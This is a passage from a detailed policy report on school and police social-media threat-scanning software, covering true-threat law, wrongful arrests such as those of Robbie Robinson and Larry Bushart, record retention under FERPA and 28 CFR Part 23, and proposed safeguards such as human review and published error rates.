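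The recklessness standard is a compromise between protecting speech and prosecuting threats. Kagan argued that if people could go to prison for words they didn't realize were threatening, they would avoid lawful speech too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand but thought recklessness was too low a standard for isolated remarks. She worried about a high school student who sends a classmate violent song lyrics, and about minorities whose language outsiders misread. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and would have kept the reasonable-person test. That test makes threats easier to prosecute, and a message can frighten a victim just as much when the sender doesn't realize it is threatening.

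A score from monitoring software cannot establish recklessness. At best, a high score means that readers would probably find the words threatening. That would roughly satisfy the reasonable-person test, which the Court ruled insufficient. Recklessness depends on what the author knew. Investigators might learn that from an interview, from the author's response to complaints, or from a message to a friend such as "everyone's going to freak out". A language model could help them find such a message among thousands, but they would still need the message as evidence.

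A true threat can also come from someone who isn't dangerous. A student who posts a fake bomb warning to get out of an exam, for example, may well have made a true threat. The student in Greenville, South Carolina, shared photos of himself with firearms before a shooting at his school, but the photos alone were probably not a true threat. Police therefore sometimes have good reason to look into a post they could not punish.

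### What a school can punish

Public schools can discipline students for speech that is not a crime. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled for students suspended for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. Under *Tinker*, a school can punish speech that causes "substantial disruption" or violates other students' rights. Officials can act before a disruption if they can reasonably predict it, but a vague fear of trouble is not enough.

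The Court limited this power off campus in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021). A Pennsylvania student who had failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad posted expletives about her school on Snapchat over a weekend, and her coaches suspended her from the junior squad for a year. The Court ruled for her, reasoning that parents normally supervise children outside school and that a school with power over students' speech all day could silence them completely. But it said schools could still act against serious bullying and threats aimed at teachers or students.

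The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied both decisions in *Leroy v. Livingston Manor* in October 2025. Calvert (2025), in *Public School Students' Online, Off-Campus Speech Rights*, describes how Case Leroy, a New York high school senior, posted a photograph of a friend kneeling on his neck with the caption "Cops got another". At the time, a jury was deliberating in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who had killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. Leroy said he meant the post as a joke and had not noticed the resemblance to Floyd's killing. He deleted it after about seven minutes, but another student had already taken a screenshot and spread it.

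The school received 23 emails about the pictures, some from people who said students would feel unsafe. The next day, it held an assembly and supervised a student demonstration. It then suspended Leroy. Calvert reports that the suspension lasted about a month, but Yona reports five days in *Second Circuit Overturns Ruling Against New York Student's Snapchat 'Joke'*. A lower court ruled for the district because of the disruption, but the Second Circuit reversed and sent the case back. It found no true threat and held that officials had gone too far in policing speech outside school. Yona notes that a message about bombing the school would have been different.

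People found and spread Leroy's post, and the disruption came from their reaction. If only a scanner has flagged a post, there may be no disruption. The school would then have to argue that it expected disruption, which is hard if no student has mentioned the post.

### Three sample posts

Suppose that a 16-year-old posts each of the following publicly from home on a Sunday evening.

"If there's a pop quiz tomorrow, I'm blowing this place up" is a joke, and a prosecutor would have a very weak case. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court protected a much more alarming remark by a young man who told a rally that if the Army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The school has a somewhat stronger case than the school in *Leroy* did, because the joke mentions an attack on the school. But unless students stay home or officials have good reason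 to expect that they will, officials should probably do no more than talk to the author.

A photograph of a rifle with the caption "don't come to school tomorrow" is a much harder case, because the result depends on who posted it. Someone planning an attack knows that the post is threatening. A student who only wants a day off very probably knows this too, and can be guilty of making a true threat despite having no plan to hurt anyone. The school could punish both, since the post targets the school and would disrupt it.

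Now suppose that the author copied the picture from someone else to warn friends. This has happened in Tennessee. NewsChannel 5's *Bill passed to require that any Tenn. school threats have to be* quotes Kyle Caldwell, whose son was arrested after reposting a threat in 2025 to inform people. It is unclear whether software or a person found the repost. If the boy assumed everyone would understand it as a warning, he did not consciously disregard the risk that they would take it as his own threat. Software that scored only the picture and caption would give all three authors' posts the same score.

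A photograph from a shooting range, with no mention of a school or a target, is neither a true threat nor a substantial disruption, even if it worries one parent. Officials in Lacey Township nevertheless punished two students because a parent was worried.

### Robbie Robinson

The arrest of Robbie Robinson, a former football player at Arizona State University, is a hard case because his words were violent. The Dallas Morning News' *The Black Box* (2022) reports that Robinson became depressed, left the team and tweeted about his frustrations. In early 2018, an athletics staff member saw the tweets and sent them to the campus police. Someone who said he was a detective messaged Robinson, who thought the message was a scam and ignored it.

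The police then entered Robinson's details into Social Sentinel, so the software was monitoring someone staff had already reported. It soon sent an alert about a tweet in which he tagged another user and wrote about trying to buy that person's gun. The tweet continued, "Spray the stadium up. Give me 25. Give me life," and ended with "I'm hurt."

More than 60 officers from two police forces, some with AR-15 rifles, converged on the apartment where Robinson was staying. He surrendered after two hours of negotiation. Police never found a gun. Prosecutors charged him with making a terrorist threat, and he spent nearly seven months in jail before pleading guilty to disrupting an educational institution, a lesser felony, and to possessing marijuana. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation.

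An officer who read that tweet had to act the same day. Robinson had mentioned a weapon, a place and a possible source for the gun, and people at the university were already worried about him. The software's task was also far easier than scanning a whole town.

It is less clear whether he had made a true threat. Robinson told the newspaper that he had been describing his past suicidal thoughts, and that police misunderstood him partly because he is Black. Part of the tweet is in the past tense ("I was about to"), which could describe a plan he had given up. But "Give me 25" sounds like a reference to a prison sentence, which suggests he knew how serious his words were. Doctors later diagnosed a schizoaffective disorder, so he may have been too ill to judge how others would read the tweet. Glen Coppersmith, who has studied how software might help prevent suicide, told the newspaper that judgments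 based on a single message are especially prone to error.

No jury ever decided the question. The Supreme Court did not decide *Counterman* until five years later. Someone who has spent seven months in jail also has a strong reason to accept a deal that lets him go home.

The size of the police response was also dangerous. The newspaper cites a 2015 Treatment Advocacy Center study that found police were 16 times more likely to kill people with mental illness than other people. Robinson called his uncle during the standoff because he expected to die.

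### Laws on school threats

Some states have made it harder for officials to use their judgment about a threat. After a shooter killed six people at the Covenant School in Nashville in March 2023, Tennessee legislators passed a law requiring people to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. A school administrator who didn't could face a misdemeanor charge. Another 2023 law required schools to expel students for at least a year for such threats. In 2024, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 887* made it a felony to recklessly threaten mass violence at a school.

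The mandatory-reporting law undermined a safeguard that vendors of monitoring software rely on. Navigate360, for example, expects schools to review alerts and dismiss the harmless ones. But a Tennessee principal who dismissed an alert about a violent joke risked prosecution if someone later called the joke a threat, so it was safer to report it to the police.

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl was chatting with classmates through her school account when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Lurye reports that Gaggle's software flagged the message and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative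 school for 20 days.

The remark was racist, and the school could reasonably have disciplined her for writing it on a school account. But it was probably not a true threat, because she was replying to friends who were teasing her. Even Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

Florida also requires schools to tell police when students hint at violence, according to Wilkins in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*. At a school in West Palm Beach, two students used a school computer to type something threatening about a teacher, then deleted it. A program called Lightspeed Alert still caught it, and a student journalist there told the Associated Press that "they were taken away like five minutes later."

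#### How many students Tennessee has charged

The best-known Tennessee cases began with reports from people, not software. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and the Nashville radio station WPLN described an 11-year-old autistic boy in Chattanooga whose classmates told a teacher that he had threatened to shoot up the school. The boy said he had only answered "yes" when one student asked another about doing so. The principal told his mother that he could return the next day, but a deputy arrested him that evening at a family birthday dinner. The school later paid the family $100,000. Another autistic student, aged 13, told a teacher that his backpack would blow up if anyone touched it. Police found a stuffed bunny inside and still charged him.

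In the first six weeks of that school year, Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga, investigated 38 threats by students, and police arrested 18 students. School officials had classed most of the threats as "low level". Of those arrested, 39 percent were Black, compared with 30 percent of students in the district, a difference of only one or two children. A third had disabilities, more than double the share in the district. That gap is larger, but it is also based on only a few students.

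Across Tennessee, police charged 442 students with making such threats in the 2022–23 school year and 519 the year after. By the end of March in the next school year, the first under the felony law, they had charged 652, ProPublica found. The youngest child was 6. In about 80 percent of cases over three school years, judges dismissed the case or sent the child to a diversion program, such as therapy or community service. These outcomes suggest that judges considered few of the children dangerous, although diversion doesn't mean that a child did nothing wrong.

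Greg Mays, a state safety official, said that the law was deterring threats and that his office was tracking fewer of them, but he did not immediately release the number. Charges can rise while threats fall if police charge a larger share of the people who make them. For example, if threats had fallen by 20 percent while charges rose by 26 percent, each threat would be about 57 percent more likely to lead to a charge.

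Other states have followed Tennessee but require prosecutors to prove different mental states. Since April 2025, Georgia has treated a death threat at a school as a felony if it terrorizes people or causes an evacuation, even if the person was only reckless. New Mexico requires proof that the person acted "intentionally and maliciously", which is more than *Counterman* requires and should protect a child who made a careless joke. But police need only probable cause to make an arrest, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime, so even a law like New Mexico's may not prevent that child from being arrested.

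### Larry Bushart's meme

Tennessee's felony law also covers adults, and in September 2025 police used it to arrest Larry Bushart, a 61-year-old retired police officer. Ten days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Bushart posted several memes under a Facebook notice about a vigil for Kirk in nearby Perry County. One showed Donald Trump with the words "We have to get over it", which Trump had said after a shooting at Perry High School in Iowa in January 2024. The caption was "This seems relevant today…"

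A person found the post. The investigator Jason Morrow wrote in an affidavit, quoted in FIRE's *Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2025), that Sheriff Nick Weems had messaged him about it. FIRE, a free-speech group that represented Bushart, says no officer ever asked Bushart what he had meant. An officer visited him, and he refused to take the post down. Police arrested him late that night, and he could not pay his $2 million bond.

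Weems defended the arrest in Scripps News' *Tennessee sheriff defends jailing liberal activist for posting Trump meme*. He said people had taken the meme to refer to Perry County High School, which had recently had a threat from a student, and some were afraid to send their children there. When asked whether he had known the meme was not about the local school, he replied, "We knew. The public did not know." FIRE found no Facebook reply that treated the meme as a threat, and the school district had no records about the meme.

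The meme was not a true threat, because quoting a politician's remark about a past shooting does not express an intention to commit one. Weems insisted that Bushart knew the post would frighten people, which sounds like recklessness, but recklessness matters only if the words themselves are threatening.

Morrow's affidavit also misapplied Tennessee's definition of mass violence. According to WomensLaw's *39-16-517. Threats of school-related mass violence; offenses and penalties*, the term means an act that a reasonable person would conclude could seriously injure or kill at least two people. Morrow used nearly the same words to describe the Facebook post, but the picture itself could not injure anyone. He also left out that the shooting had happened in Iowa.

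NewsChannel 5 reports that Bushart was free the day after Weems's admission and that prosecutors dropped the charge. He had spent 37 days in jail, lost his job and missed his granddaughter's birth. Rico's *Tenn. man jailed over Charlie Kirk post wins $835,000 settlement* (2026) reports that Tennessee officials agreed in May 2026 to pay him $835,000. Weems and Morrow did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Sheriff Settles False Arrest Suit Over Kirk Post* (2026).

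The sheriff already knew about the quotation and the Iowa shooting, so more accurate software would not have helped Bushart, even though a current language model could probably have identified both in seconds.

Tennessee narrowed its reporting law in 2026. Since July, people have had to report a threat only if it is credible, meaning that it causes someone to "reasonably expect" an act of mass violence, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2026 Legislative Report* (2026). This lets a principal dismiss an obvious joke. It seems that the new test would not have applied to Bushart's post, although NewsChannel 5 reported that it would have. As ProPublica points out, police still don't have to consider whether a threat is credible before they arrest someone, and Bushart's case began with a sheriff, who didn't need a report from a school.

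### Why officials act early

Officials who respond harshly to threats have usually seen what can happen when someone ignores one. In May 2023, the FBI received tips that someone on the chat platform Discord had threatened to shoot up a middle school. Sheriff's deputies in Georgia interviewed a 13-year-old boy, who denied writing the threats, and found no grounds for an arrest. In September 2024, police charged the same boy with killing four people at Apalachee High School. Deputies could not have justified an arrest without evidence that he had written the posts, but the tips were a good reason to check again later whether he had access to a gun.

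Threats also come in faster than officials can easily assess them. NewsChannel 5 reported that Tennessee's homeland security agents recorded 321 reports of school threats between August 1 and September 14 of one year, about seven a day. Hamilton County Sheriff Austin Garrett told county commissioners that his officers "don't pick and choose". Cameron Sexton, the Republican sponsor of the felony law, argued that making examples of the first few people would show others that the state was serious.

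Arresting everyone is a simple rule that protects officials from blame. But Ben Connor, a school board member in Hamilton County, warned that police who keep arresting children for "silly things" may stop noticing credible threats. Severe penalties also don't necessarily fall on the most dangerous students. ProPublica reports that a student who later carried out a shooting at a Nashville school had received only a suspension for threatening a girl with a weapon. By contrast, a 10-year-old who pointed a finger gun was expelled for a year.

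Suppose that 1 in 1,000 school threats comes from someone who would carry it out. If police dismissed every threat, they would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would eventually miss an attack. Arresting every author would mean jailing 999 people who would not have attacked for each one who would. Police could instead spend three hours on each threat, finding the author, speaking to the family and asking about weapons. That would take about 3,000 hours for each attacker, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work, but it would do far less harm than 999 arrests. It would also give police some evidence of what each author meant before they decided whether to arrest them.

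## How long are flagged posts kept, and who receives them?

A false alert can remain on file long after the author deletes the post and an official dismisses the alert. Vendors, schools and police forces each keep copies under different rules, and no single American law makes them all delete a post that turns out to be harmless.

Late one night, David Cittadino, the school superintendent in Old Bridge, New Jersey, received a Social Sentinel alert about a post. In Cittadino's paraphrase, the writer had no problem with "taking out a bunch of people all at once". KQED's *When School Safety Becomes School Surveillance* reports that Cittadino contacted the police, who went to the writer's home and decided that the threat was not serious. The writer was not a current student in the district.

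It is unclear what records remain from that night, but an alert like this could leave copies in five places. The vendor has a copy on its servers, and the school has one in an inbox or a student's file. Officers who visit a home normally write a report. They can also send the information to a fusion center as a suspicious activity report, a standard way for police to share tips. The center can then pass it to the FBI through its eGuardian system. Most false alerts probably go no further than the school.

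If an alert is passed on, nobody can easily recall every copy. Deleting a post removes it from the platform but not from the alert. A superintendent who dismisses the alert has no control over the police report. Even after the police close their case, the fusion center may still have the original tip unless someone sends it a correction.

Retention periods are hard to find. The Brennan Center for Justice studied hundreds of police departments and found that only about half have a public policy on social media surveillance. The flagged posts that four public colleges released to The Dallas Morning News dated from November 2015 to March 2019, so someone had kept the oldest for more than three years. The release also shows that outsiders can obtain flagged posts through public-records requests.

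Police can also keep posts after a platform has cut off the vendor. *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (Levinson-Waldman and Dyson, 2022) describes a 2020 trial in which the tool ABTShield sent the Los Angeles police about 70,000 tweets a day. Twitter later ended the company's access, but that could not remove the tweets police already had. The Brennan Center published data from the trial in December 2021.

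### Student records and FERPA

The main federal law on school files is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. It covers records that a school, or a company acting for it, maintains and that directly relate to a student. This probably includes an alert that a school files under a student's name. Parents can inspect these records and ask for corrections, and the school usually needs written consent to share them. Students take over these rights when they turn 18 or start college. FERPA does not protect adults with no connection to the school, such as Amanda Lafrenais, and it sets no deadline for deleting records.

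FERPA lets schools share student records without consent in a health or safety emergency. Its regulations require an "articulable and significant threat", and officials must record what the threat was and whom they told. They can rely on what they know at the time, so an alarming alert may justify a call to the police even if it later proves harmless. FERPA does not then require the police to destroy their copy of the records.

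FERPA's definition of education records also excludes records that a school's law enforcement unit creates and keeps for law enforcement purposes, so parents have no right under FERPA to see or correct them. In Brazosport, alerts went to both the superintendent and the district's police chief, so the same alert about a student could be an education record in the superintendent's inbox and a police record in the chief's.

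Even when a file counts as an education record, the right to a correction may not help much. If the file records that software flagged a post and the principal dismissed the alert, that entry is accurate even if the alert was wrong. Parents would have to argue that the entry is misleading or invades the student's privacy. If the school still refuses to change it after a hearing, parents can add their own statement to the file.

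### Florida's two portals

Before the Parkland shooting, several people had worried about the gunman but had not always shared their concerns with each other. Florida responded by creating the Florida Schools Safety Portal, which opened in August 2019. The state wanted it to show school discipline, police, mental health and child welfare records, tips and social media scans in one place. Districts could choose whether to use the social media tool, according to WLRN (2019). Social Sentinel refused to connect its service, saying it was not comfortable with "an extensive database of student profiles".

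The portal never worked as intended. Privacy rules let only police see the police records and only school officials see the discipline records, which also limited how much any one official could learn about a child. EdScoop's *Florida ‘student safety’ database fell short, commission says* reports that Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff who chaired the state's school safety commission, considered the portal nearly useless because most users could see only what they already had. He said its builders had been asked to do "in essence, the impossible". The Florida Auditor General (2020) found that it had opened 243 days late and had not significantly improved access to information.

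The portal still exists. State law now calls it a "unified search tool" and still lists social media posts among its sources, according to the Florida Senate's *1001.212 Office of Safe Schools* (2025). In May 2026, the Florida Auditor General's *Department of Education Office of Safe Schools* (2026) reported that the portal's controls for checking users' identities needed improvement, but withheld details for security reasons.

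A newer portal, which the law required by August 2025, holds the state's threat assessments and probably matters more for students who have been wrongly flagged. The Florida Department of Education's *Florida Harm Prevention and Threat Management Manual* (2026) requires school staff to tell the chair of the school's threat management team about anything that may be a threat. The chair must record every report on a form that includes the student's name, race and disability plans. Staff presumably don't have to report a flagged post if they can see it is a song lyric, but they must if they are unsure.

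The chair can close a report as "Unfounded" after finding no factual basis for it. The principal and a district coordinator then review that decision, and the form stays in the portal permanently. Until 2025, schools kept these records "as long as determined useful" by a threat management team, according to the Florida Department of Education's *6A-1.0955 Education Records*. The rule also requires school boards to provide for removing information that is "no longer useful", which is hard to reconcile with keeping unfounded reports permanently.

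State colleges and universities may soon receive the records too. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to school safety* (2026) requires schools to send them certain students' records, and in July 2026 the State Board of Education considered a rule to carry this out. The Florida Department of Education's draft would require schools to transfer all threat reports "regardless of the outcome or level of concern". A university could therefore receive a report about a joke a student made at 13, even if the school dismissed it at the time.

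Florida lets parents see their child's records, requires a quarterly audit of who has access to the portal, and allows fines of up to $2,000 for misusing a record. But the manual's list of required notices to parents does not include one for a report that the chair immediately closes as unfounded. The chair normally talks to the student, who may tell their parents, but otherwise the parents might not know there is a record to ask for.

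### How an old flag affects the next one

Florida's manual tells the chair to consider a student's history of similar behavior when deciding whether to refer a new report to the full team. This makes sense if the earlier reports were about real threats, but reports caused by software errors can make a harmless student look dangerous.

A second alert adds almost no evidence if it has the same cause as the first. If a student's deer-hunting picture set off the scanner last November, a similar picture will probably set it off this November. In the worked example, the odds that a student is planning an attack are about 1 to 1,100 after one alert, and they would still be about 1 to 1,100 after a second alert of this kind. An official who treated the second alert as new evidence would multiply by the likelihood ratio of 90 again and wrongly get odds of about 1 to 12.

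When a Florida team reviews a student's case, it can also raise the student's level of concern but cannot lower it. A team that puts a student on a monitoring plan must keep the plan in place for at least 90, 180 or 365 days, depending on whether it rates the concern low, medium or high, though it can ease the plan's requirements at a review. The plan can include monitoring the student's social media, which gives officials more posts that they could misread.

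Families worry about how strangers will read such a file. A friend took a picture of Eric, a Miami-Dade student, with a pellet gun that looked like a rifle. Eric says he did not know that the friend had added the caption "Don't come to school Monday" and sent the picture to others on Snapchat. Someone reported it, and the district eventually moved Eric from an A-rated school to a C-rated one. His father told NPR, in a story carried by KQED, that anyone who read the record without knowing what had happened would refuse to admit Eric. The report came from a person, but a false alert from a scanner about a similar picture could leave the same kind of record.

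### California's deletion rule

California gives students more control through Section 49073.6 of its Education Code, which applies to school districts that collect information from their students' social media. Eduverse's *Pupil records* has an undated copy of the section that it describes as current, and the text matches the California Legislature's *Pupil records* (2014).

Before starting such a program, a district must notify students and parents and let the public comment at a board meeting. It may keep only information that "pertains directly to school safety or to pupil safety". Students can see what the district has collected about them and correct or delete it. The district must destroy the information within a year after the student turns 18 or leaves the district, whichever comes first.

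The law also requires a district's contract with a vendor to forbid the vendor from selling the information, using it for other purposes, or sharing it with anyone except the district and the student's family. This seems to prevent a vendor from sending alerts about students directly to the city police, although the district can still forward them. The vendor must destroy the information when the contract's terms have been met.

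However, a district could keep a dismissed alert about a 13-year-old for almost six years if nobody asks for its deletion. The law doesn't specify whether a district can refuse to delete a confirmed threat. It covers only enrolled students, so it would not have helped the author in Old Bridge. It also doesn't require the police to delete copies that a school has sent them.

### Police intelligence files

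The main federal rule on shared police intelligence, 28 CFR Part 23, covers criminal-intelligence systems that receive money under a 1968 crime-control law. Its current text dates from 1993.

According to NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*, an agency may enter a person in such a system only if there is reasonable suspicion. This means there are enough facts for a trained officer to see a "reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable crime. The agency may not record political, religious or social views unless they directly relate to the suspected crime. It must log who receives the information and why, and tell recipients about corrections. Within five years, it must delete the record or confirm that the record still meets the rules.

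These rules would keep nearly all false alerts out of the system, because at a precision of 0.09 percent, an alert alone is very weak grounds for suspecting anyone. But NCIRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from a federally run training site, states that Part 23 does not apply to tips and leads, including suspicious activity reports. A fusion center can therefore store a flagged post as a tip without reasonable suspicion, and Part 23 does not limit how long the center keeps it.

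Exempting tips makes sense because police often have to write one down and investigate it before they can tell whether anyone deserves suspicion. But the exemption has no time limit. A single search can also return both tips and intelligence records, as long as the system labels them differently. An officer who searches for a name during a traffic stop might see it in the results and overlook the label.

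The agency can also renew a record beyond the five-year limit if it finds that the person is still reasonably suspected of current criminal activity. A new address is not enough. If the agency has properly listed a gang as a criminal organization, it can add the gang's members without separate suspicion of each one. It can also name people who are not suspects, such as a suspect's relatives, as "noncriminal identifying information" if the information is relevant and carries a disclaimer. The provision covering relatives matters in cities like Boston, where officers follow the accounts of gang members' families.

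Federal agencies also copy social media information to one another. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Social Media Monitoring*, the account names that visa applicants give the State Department go into a database that feeds a DHS screening system. In pilot programs, DHS's immigration service could not reliably match accounts with the people it was checking, so some files could contain a stranger's posts. Agents can also misread the right person's posts, as in 2012, when they refused entry to a British man who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", meaning that he planned to party there.

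### Catt v. United Kingdom

European judges have ruled against keeping a peaceful protester's data without a firm time limit. John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties, had regularly attended demonstrations against an arms factory in Brighton, England. Some other protesters were violent. Police twice arrested Catt for obstructing the highway, but he was never convicted. In 2010, he learned that a police database on extremism contained 66 entries mentioning him, some about events such as a trade union conference.

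The police refused to delete the entries, and Britain's Supreme Court sided with them in 2015. In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8, the right to private life. The judges accepted that police had good reason to collect information about the demonstrations, but saw no pressing need to keep the entries on Catt. The police had no maximum retention period, only a rule to review records after at least six years. The entries also revealed his political opinions, which require stronger protection.

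The government argued that finding and deleting the entries would be too much work. The court replied that a government cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty to justify keeping the entries. Vendors and police forces that copy alerts into several systems could face the same objection. The ruling does not set a maximum retention period or prohibit police from keeping evidence of real threats, and it has no force in the United States. But a European police force that kept dismissed alerts forever would find that very hard to defend.

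### Should dismissed alerts be deleted sooner?

The best reason to keep alerts is that a series of posts can reveal a danger that no single post does. The FBI had received tips about the boy charged with the Apalachee High School shooting about 16 months before it happened. If deputies had deleted everything about him after 30 days, the next officer to hear his name would have had no warning. The deputies could not prove that he had written the reported threat, but they had not established that it was harmless. A retention rule therefore needs a category for unresolved alerts as well as for dismissed and confirmed ones.

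Suppose the district in the worked example deletes dismissed alerts after 30 days, keeps unresolved ones for two years and keeps confirmed threats for five. Its scanner sends 10,000 false alerts and 9 real ones. Officials confirm 6 of the real alerts, leave 2 unresolved and wrongly dismiss 1. They also leave 100 false alerts unresolved and dismiss the rest. After 30 days, the district has 108 alerts on file instead of 10,009.

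If officials dismiss a real threat and the same person posts again two months later, nobody can look up the first alert. But if the district had kept everything, that alert would be one of 9,901 dismissed ones, so officials could learn almost nothing from an old dismissal about whether someone was dangerous. The rule works only if officials use the unresolved category honestly. An official who fears blame might mark every alert unresolved, and the district would then keep nearly all of them for two years.

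Keeping flags for a shorter time also leaves fewer people with a record. If software wrongly flags 1 harmless post in 10,000, and each student publishes 100 posts a year, about 10 students in a school of 1,000 will have a false flag from the past year. If the school keeps every flag, about 58 of those students will have one after six years.

Another reason to keep alerts is to audit how often they are wrong, as in Lawrence, Kansas. But a district can count its false alerts by keeping only each alert's date, type and reason for dismissal. Removing the author's name from a public post does not make it anonymous, because anyone who searches for the wording may find the author. An auditor checking for bias against a dialect would need the wording, so the district could keep a small random sample of flagged posts that only the auditor can open.

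Fast deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a deleted alert may have been their only proof of monitoring in a lawsuit. A district could reduce this problem by telling people about an alert before deleting it, though 10,000 false alerts would require 10,000 notices.

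## What safeguards are proposed before an alert reaches the authorities?

Researchers and civil liberties groups have proposed safeguards for every step from buying scanning software to calling the police. Hardly anyone has tested them on software that scans public posts, so most of the evidence comes from related systems or from places where a safeguard failed.

### A public vote before purchase

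The Brennan Center's *Principles for Social Media Use by Law Enforcement* (2024) recommends that local governments hold a public hearing and approve any contract before police buy monitoring software. Two of the center's lawyers gave similar advice in a 2020 piece for Brookings, and also wanted police to pause most existing monitoring until the hearings were over.

Since 2016, the ACLU has promoted a model ordinance that requires police to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology, and Oakland, San Francisco and Boston have passed similar ones. Boston's ordinance made the names of the police department's tools public, but police kept using Chorus after the council voted to block it. The Brennan Center found that the department had been drafting social media rules since February 2022 and had not finished them by May 2026. In San Francisco, voters weakened the ordinance in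 2024 by letting police try new technology for a year before seeking approval.

An approval rule is weak if police can ignore it without consequences. The Brennan Center suggests laws that would let people sue when a department breaks its own social media policy. City ordinances also tend to cover only city departments, while most American school districts have their own elected boards. A school board can hold a hearing itself, as California already requires for programs that collect students' posts.

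A council or school board could also ban the software. Nobody has shown that scanning public posts prevents attacks, so a ban would not measurably reduce safety, though it might mean missing an occasional suicidal student of the kind officials credit Social Sentinel with finding. Police would still receive tips and reports from the platforms, and could still read posts themselves.

### Independent tests with published error rates

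The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a memo by J.B. Branch, recommends that states require a checklist before a school district buys high-risk software. The district would record how often the product is wrong, who tested it and whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale. It would also publish an impact assessment with a two- or three-page summary for parents. The memo calls for figures and a description of the method instead of vague assurances such as "tested for bias".

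A test need not be very large to be useful. Suppose a university runs a scanner on 10,000 harmless posts, including hunting pictures, song lyrics and tweets in African American English, and on 200 real or realistic threats. If the scanner flags 100 of the harmless posts, its false-positive rate on such material is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. If it catches 180 of the threats, its catch rate is probably between about 85 and 94 percent. A district could use these rates in the base-rate calculation to estimate how many false alerts it would get. This would be far more informative than a vendor's claim that it has reduced false positives by some unstated amount.

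The test result would go out of date when the vendor changed its model, so the Federation of American Scientists also wants annual performance reports and permission that expires after three years unless the state renews it. Even a good result would show only that the software recognizes threatening words, not that it can identify who means them.

### Limits on search terms and on following people

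Under the Brennan Center's principles, police could view or collect posts only if specific facts gave them reasonable grounds to think the posts were relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. They could also search for safety risks before a large public event, with approval from a chief or senior deputy. Officers would record every search term, hashtag and name, and why they needed it. If they found no sign of a crime, they would delete what they had collected after the event.

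Federal agents have much more freedom. FBI agents may search public posts before opening any kind of inquiry, according to Just Security's *Guardrails needed for FBI access to social media monitoring*.

A case from Oregon shows why search terms matter. An investigator at the state's justice department used a monitoring tool to search for terms including "Black Lives Matter" and found tweets by the head of the department's civil rights division, who had posted artwork from an album by the rap group Public Enemy. The investigator mistook the artwork for a threat, and the official eventually lost his job. A rule limiting searches to threats would have prevented this search, although software that analyzes images could still misread an album cover.

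The Brennan Center's standard would stop police from scanning a whole town for unknown attackers, because no investigation exists before the software finds something. Its supporters would probably consider that an advantage. A looser rule could let police scan for explicit threats but forbid them to add political slogans or the names of movements or religions as search terms. Vendors would need to enforce such a rule in the software and log every change to the search terms, since Social Sentinel's customers could add their own despite the company's public assurances.

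Police sometimes have good reason to follow a named person's posts. In Arizona, university staff were already worried about Robbie Robinson when campus police entered his details into Social Sentinel. A federal guide, *Developing a Policy on the Use of Social Media* (2013), advises police forces to specify what authorization officers need for each level of activity, from viewing public pages to contacting a suspect through an undercover profile. Following a named person's posts could require a supervisor's approval and a written reason. The Brennan Center proposes that a senior officer review, at least every 45 days, any collection likely to reveal political or religious activity.

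### Human review

The Federation of American Scientists wants trained staff to review every output of high-risk school software, and says no school should punish a student based on the software alone. If reviewers read the 9 true and 10,000 false alerts from the worked example, and passed on 90 percent of the true alerts and 2 percent of the false ones, about 8 true and 200 false alerts would remain. The share of alerts that are true would rise from 0.09 percent to about 4 percent.

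This would spare almost 9,800 people further attention. But about 24 of every 25 remaining alerts would still be false, so a reviewer's approval would be poor grounds for an arrest. The 2 percent figure is also an assumption. Reviewers can easily dismiss a tweet about a basketball clinic, but they may do no better than the software on a stranger's ambiguous joke.

Reviewers also get tired. School and state officials told Moore and colleagues that staff often could not get through the hundreds or thousands of excerpts that software flagged in a day. One state official called the software "very overwhelming" and said schools needed a full-time person to handle it but lacked the resources.

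Even attentive reviewers tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. Real threats are even rarer among alerts, about 1 in 1,100 in the worked example. If reviewers missed 30 percent of them, they would catch only about 6 of the 9 real threats in that example. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check to address a similar problem. A vendor could also insert test threats into the alert queue, which would keep reviewers attentive and measure how many threats they catch.

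Reviewers may also defer to the software. A reviewer who sees the label "high confidence" may hesitate to dismiss the alert, especially if a mistake could lead to deaths. If reviewers therefore passed on 20 percent of the false alerts instead of 2 percent, about 2,000 would remain and precision would fall to 0.4 percent. To reduce this risk, the vendor could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

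Human review also fails if police respond to an alert that a reviewer has dismissed. In October 2025, a gun-detection camera at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a weapon. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* reports that school staff recognized the mistake and canceled the alert within about two minutes. At least six police cars came anyway, according to a lawsuit by four students, who say officers handcuffed and searched them. A state inspector found that the school had failed to delegate authority properly and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system.

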